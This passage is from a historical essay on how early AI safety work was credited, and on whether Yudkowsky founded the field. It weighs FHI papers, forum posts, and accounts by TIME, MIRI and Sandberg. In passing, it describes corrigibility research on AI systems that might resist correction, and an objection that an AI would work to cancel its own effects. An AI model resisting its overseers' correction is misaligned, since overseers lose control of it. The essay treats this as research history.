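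Even Bostrom's correction to indifference is uncredited where the 2015 paper still relies on it, in a condition on how the possible worlds are grouped. Armstrong thanks Bostrom first in a list of 17 people, but says the names are "in no particular order" and does not connect any of them with a particular idea.

Some ideas had become so familiar that authors stopped giving a source. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still cited the wiki page for the paperclip maximiser, and they also listed a 2003 paper in which Bostrom had already used the example. In 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein opened with an AI that makes paperclips but cited only *Superintelligence*, for the general danger of such goals. Soares and Fallenstein asked how anyone could tell an AI not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2008, using the example of a spinning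 hard drive, but they did not cite him for it.

### Forum posts as references

These papers give little support to the idea that journals are to blame for the missing credit, though editors often dislike references to blogs and forums. *Minds and Machines* printed the reference to the LessWrong wiki along with Yudkowsky's web documents. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote for an academic book and thank anonymous reviewers, yet their references include a LessWrong post by Muehlhauser and an Overcoming Bias post by Hanson. (MIRI's copy of the chapter has minor changes from the printed one, so the two reference lists may differ slightly.) Soares and Fallenstein, who had no outside editor, cite a LessWrong post by Rob Bensinger with its author, title and date, as they would a journal article.

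Armstrong, however, put forum posts in the footnotes of a workshop paper and a preprint, neither of which went through a journal editor. The 2017 paper has keywords and a corresponding author, so he and Levinstein may have written it for a journal and expected an editor to object to forum posts as references. But an editor that strict would probably have objected to them in footnotes too.

The posts on reduced impact may be missing simply because they were drafts. Researchers seldom cite their own drafts, and Armstrong had no duty to do so. The comments are different, because other people wrote them. Armstrong seems to have accepted in principle that commenters should be thanked, since he had asked readers of one draft whether he had left them out of the acknowledgements, and he and Sotala had thanked the LessWrong community as a whole. Many commenters used pseudonyms, which makes it awkward,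 though not impossible, to thank them individually in a formal paper.

MIRI was inconsistent too. Its research guide linked to Armstrong's posts on reduced impact. But in the agenda from about the same time, Soares and Fallenstein refer readers to the Oracle article for more on low impact, even though the posts contained formulas for measuring it. They cannot have objected to LessWrong as a source, since they cite Bensinger's post. Perhaps they preferred a published article where one existed, or thought the formulas too unfinished to recommend.

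Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 paper cites the seven posts only in footnotes, which give web addresses without titles or dates. Its reference list does not mention LessWrong, so anyone who counts citations from reference lists will miss these posts.

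## Does the record support the claim that one person founded the field?

Judging by their references, Armstrong and his co-authors saw Yudkowsky as one of several people who had worked on the dangers of AI before them. Journalists and publishers often credit him with a larger role, and some write that he founded AI safety or AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals that people intend.

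### Who calls him the founder

Yudkowsky made the claim himself in a short TED talk in 2023. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he "more or less founded the field two decades ago", when nobody else found it rewarding enough to work on. The remark is less boastful in context, because he also said that he had wanted to start early so that people would be less rushed later, and that he considered himself to have failed.

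Most other versions of the claim are weaker. In an author's note beside Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 opinion piece, TIME described him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". In its 2023 list of influential people in AI, TIME called him "one of the founders of the field of AI alignment". Hachette Book Group calls him "one of the founding researchers of the field of AGI alignment". Anyone who accepts these descriptions can also call Bostrom or Omohundro a founder.

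A few writers do credit the field to one person. IAI's undated speaker page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, states that he "founded the field of AI Safety". DT Next's profile *DoomsdAI*, from 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI safety "a field he more or less invented". But the profile also describes him as "among the first to warn" of the risks, which implies that other people were warning of them too.

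In its current biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, MIRI calls him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment" and a co-founder of the institute, but does not claim that he founded the field alone. The biography mentions TIME's list, so MIRI cannot have finished it before 2023. An apparently older MIRI biography with the same title describes him as a widely cited decision theorist and doesn't mention founding a field. It lists a book chapter from 2014, so MIRI seems to have started calling him a founder of the field at least fourteen years after he co-founded the institute.

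These descriptions are not independent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Penguin uses the same words as MIRI, including "influential work spanning more than twenty years", so both probably took them from one text. The author's note in TIME says Yudkowsky began working on the problem in 2001, as he said at TED, and authors often supply such notes themselves. The phrase "more or less invented" is also very close to his own wording. The number of people who repeat the description is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

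The claim was still in use in 2026, when the podcast host Liron Shapira called Eliezer Yudkowsky "the man who laid the foundation for the AI safety movement" in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. His guest, Holly Elmore, runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. She objected to Yudkowsky's public behaviour and to what she described as his old plan, which was for MIRI to build a powerful AI and use it to change the course of the world without asking anyone. Her objections concern how he has used his influence, so someone could agree with them and still think he founded the field.

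### Which field?

The descriptions also refer to different fields, as some writers name AI safety and others AI alignment or AGI alignment. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and their organisations talk about their own work.

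Who came first depends a good deal on the definition. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics* at AAAI's main conference. They imagined someone telling a software assistant to free some disk space and then finding that it had deleted irreplaceable files. They proposed giving planning programs two kinds of rule, one for conditions the program must never disturb and one for conditions it may disturb but must restore afterwards. Their proposal resembles reduced impact, which Armstrong first posted about eighteen years later, although Weld and Etzioni wanted designers to list the conditions and Armstrong hoped to avoid such a list.

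Under the simple definition, Yudkowsky can't have founded AI safety, because Weld and Etzioni were working on it seven years before him. His supporters presumably mean a narrower field, the study of how to control machines at least as capable as people, whereas Weld and Etzioni had ordinary programs in mind. The claim is only worth testing for this narrower field.

### Accounts with more than one founder

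FHI's own history is the longest account that does not put Yudkowsky at the centre. Sandberg writes that for many of its topics FHI was "not the only early actor", and that many of the people around it did "the lion's share of field building". On AI, he claims that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", which implies that other people were already having them. His two examples are Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would want some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

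Elsewhere in the same report, however, Sandberg takes too much credit for the institute. He lists basic concepts "originally invented at FHI", and the first is existential risk. In his own footnotes, he traces this to a paper that Bostrom published in 2002, three years before FHI existed. Another is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a future technology could do. Sandberg credits it to Eric Drexler, who was already known for it when he joined FHI in 2011. The institute hired people who had good ideas and later counted the ideas as its own. People do something similar on a larger scale when they credit Yudkowsky with a whole field.

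Two accounts by people outside FHI also credit several founders. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how people discuss AI risk on LessWrong, attributes the theoretical foundations of alignment to researchers "such as" Yudkowsky in 2001, Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The dates are those of the works cited. Bostrom had published on superintelligence earlier than his date suggests, in a 1998 paper on how soon it might arrive.

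The other account comes from critics of the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that has grown since the early 2000s, when people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and advanced AI began to merge into one group. They argue that its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. If that is right, the field may not have a single founder, because it grew out of several groups. But Ahmed and colleagues were mainly studying how the community sustains itself, and someone could accept all of their analysis and still think that Yudkowsky founded the first of those groups.

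### The first warning

People who say that Yudkowsky founded the field could mean that he was the first to warn of the danger, that he was the first to treat it as a technical problem, that he built the institutions and found the audience, or that he produced the literature. He might have done only some of these.

He was not the first to warn of the danger. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that if people use a machine they cannot easily interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

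Good's main point was that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, and he mentioned the danger only in passing. Yudkowsky started from a similar position. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI development, and began to worry about the risks afterwards. He said at TED that he had worked on what people now call alignment since 2001, about forty years after Wiener's warning.

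Bostrom was also early to write about the risk from AI. Sandberg says that people at FHI had discussed existential risk from AI "for many years" before it became a main research topic around 2009, and he cites an old essay on Bostrom's website as support. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as one way humanity could die out.

Still, this part of the claim matters least, because someone can found a field without being the first to notice its subject, as long as other people take up the work. Wiener and Good were famous, and their warnings were in print for decades, but no one started a research programme because of them.

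### The first technical proposal

Yudkowsky has a much better claim to being the first to treat the danger as a design problem. In 2001 he released *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document about how to build an AI's goals so that it stays friendly while it rewrites its own program. In one of the proposals, the AI treats its given goals as an approximation of what its programmers meant, so it takes their corrections as evidence about the real goal and has no reason to resist them.

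Researchers at FHI and MIRI were still arguing about versions of this idea fourteen years later. A LessWrong reader urged Armstrong to consider something similar. *Corrigibility*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, rejects the view that uncertainty about its goals is enough to make an AI accept correction. That view is close to his own early proposal.

*Creating Friendly AI* has obvious weaknesses. Yudkowsky wrote it almost entirely in prose, the institute he had co-founded published it, and no referee approved it. But it addresses what the designers should build, which Wiener and Good had not done. Bostrom came close in 2003, when he argued that the first superintelligence should have a friendly top-level goal, but only in a short paper on ethics. Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives is mainly about the danger rather than a design to prevent it.

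Anders Sandberg is Yudkowsky's closest rival by date. He gave a talk called "Friendly Superintelligence" in 2001, four years before he could have joined FHI. The year alone doesn't show which of them was first, and the title suggests that they weren't working independently. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, so Sandberg may have taken the word from him, or they may have been discussing the same ideas with each other. According to DT Next, Yudkowsky spent a lot of time online as a young man with the Extropians, a group of futurists. Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson also wrote on the Extropians' mailing list. If the field began in one place, that list is at least as good a candidate as Oxford or the Singularity Institute.

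The papers that FHI published from 2010 to 2017 can't settle whether one person founded the field. They show whom Armstrong had read and whom he chose to credit, but not who had an idea first. For example, his references to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter are good evidence that he knew the chapter, but someone else could have made the same points on a mailing list in 1998.

To find out who was first, a historian would have to read the archives of the Extropians' list and of SL4, a list Yudkowsky started to discuss superintelligence, along with dated copies of the early web documents. Authors revised these documents without always noting the changes, so a page with an early date may contain later ideas. Until somebody does this work, the evidence supports at most the claim that Yudkowsky wrote the first long technical treatment that people still know about.

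### Institutions and readers

The Singularity Institute opened five years before FHI, and Yudkowsky then did more than anyone else to attract readers to its subject. FHI helped start Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, but a large share of their readers came for Yudkowsky's writing. Armstrong depended on those readers to find the flaws in his posts.

He also reached people with money and power. DT Next reports that in 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major backer. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". These facts are impressive, but they are odd evidence for this claim because both companies were founded to build advanced AI. They show that he made people take such AI seriously, but not that he made them study how to control it.

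Most of FHI's money clearly did not depend on Yudkowsky. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about the institute, Ough reports that Bostrom heard through another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and Ough writes that a small part of this paid for what Bostrom called "a little space" to work on big questions. According to Sandberg, about 60% of FHI's money from 2005 to 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the insurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Some of those donors may have learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky.

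FHI reached people who were unlikely to read a forum. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at its conference in January 2011, months after Yudkowsky had introduced him to Thiel. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference in Oxford on the philosophy of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller the next year. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. Yudkowsky had never had much success with this audience and may not have wanted to reach it.

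Other people founded the field's other institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012, while he was still closely involved with FHI. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that Sandberg calls influential, and its grants that year included $1.8 million for researchers at FHI. In 2017 Allan Dafoe came to FHI to start a programme on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and then left the university to become an independent organisation.

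Yudkowsky therefore has a strong claim to have created the first organisation and most of the first audience. The academic side would probably have developed more slowly without him, but it had its own money and leader. It's impossible to say how much more slowly, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already influencing each other before LessWrong existed, as Yudkowsky's 2008 comment on Oracles shows.

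### The papers

If "founded the field" means "wrote the literature", the claim is false. Yudkowsky co-wrote two of the 28 Oxford papers on AI risk from 2011 to 2017. That count is a little unfair to him because he worked in California, not at Oxford. The 2014 special issue from FHI's conference is a better test because anyone could submit an abstract. Yudkowsky was not among its twelve authors.

His supporters can accept this and still argue that the others were developing a programme he had started. This is the best argument for calling him the founder, and the Oxford papers give it a good deal of support. They borrow some of his terms, cite his box experiments and present reduced impact as an alternative to his Friendly AI. Papers had to mention his work even when they rejected it, which shows that he had a great deal of influence on the field.

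The field's vocabulary came from several people. Bostrom contributed "existential risk", "orthogonality" and "domesticity", Omohundro contributed "drives", and Armstrong contributed "utility indifference".

The history of the ideas is a more serious problem for the claim that one person founded the field. Armstrong developed indifference at Oxford with Bostrom's help, and neither *Utility indifference* nor the forum post credits Yudkowsky with the method. Yudkowsky joined the work only later, with *Corrigibility*.

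Reduced impact is an even clearer case, because Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was wrong. He told Armstrong so in 2012, and Armstrong continued for another five years. If the field had been one man's programme, this work would have stopped in 2012. Yudkowsky did make a good objection, that an AI would work to cancel its own effects, and later researchers had to deal with it. His criticism helped to shape this part of the literature, but people aren't usually credited with founding work they argued against.

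Yudkowsky and Armstrong usually wrote about AI as an agent that tries to achieve a goal in the world, but FHI also employed people who rejected this picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), as Sandberg summarises it, Drexler argued that many situations don't require such an agent. He thought companies were more likely to build many AI services, each for a limited task, which could give people most of the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks. Sandberg thinks this anticipated many later developments. Whether or not he is right, a field that includes both Drexler and Yudkowsky did not develop from one person's ideas alone.

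Oxford's researchers also presented these ideas for other academics to judge, which Yudkowsky had mostly not done. They did so first at FHI's own conferences and later at a major AI conference. A field needs people who can check its work without already agreeing with its aims, and a forum run by its supporters can only partly provide them.

### Would Bostrom or Armstrong be a better founder?

The record doesn't support replacing Yudkowsky with somebody at Oxford as the field's one founder, though some journalists already tell the story that way. When FHI closed in 2024, The Decoder's headline began *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* and went on to say that his institute had failed to survive academia. Bostrom wrote the field's most successful book, *Superintelligence*, and as director he decided what FHI worked on. But the book came out thirteen years after *Creating Friendly AI*,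 and it owed a good deal to FHI's study group.

Stories about Bostrom, like those about Yudkowsky, are more appealing when one person does everything, which makes them less reliable as history. According to Ough, people at FHI used to say that Bostrom sat next to James Martin at a dinner for Oxford's donors and won him over by talking about the future. Ough notes that the details are hazy after twenty years. The less exciting version, which involves Savulescu and the university's fundraisers, includes more of the people who were needed.

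Armstrong is an even less likely founder. He started in about 2010, when the Singularity Institute was ten years old. He was important to the Oxford papers, but he also stands out in them because his drafts are still public. A list of one institute's publications will also make its most productive members look central. A list that started from the AGI conferences would give more space to people such as Hall, Waser and Hibbard, who were publishing on the subject before Armstrong's work reached a journal.

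FHI's closing statement is open to the same doubt. In it, FHI claimed to have "inspired the emergence of a vibrant ecosystem of organizations" over nineteen years. This is partly true, since its former staff run several of them, but MIRI, one of the best-known, is five years older than FHI.
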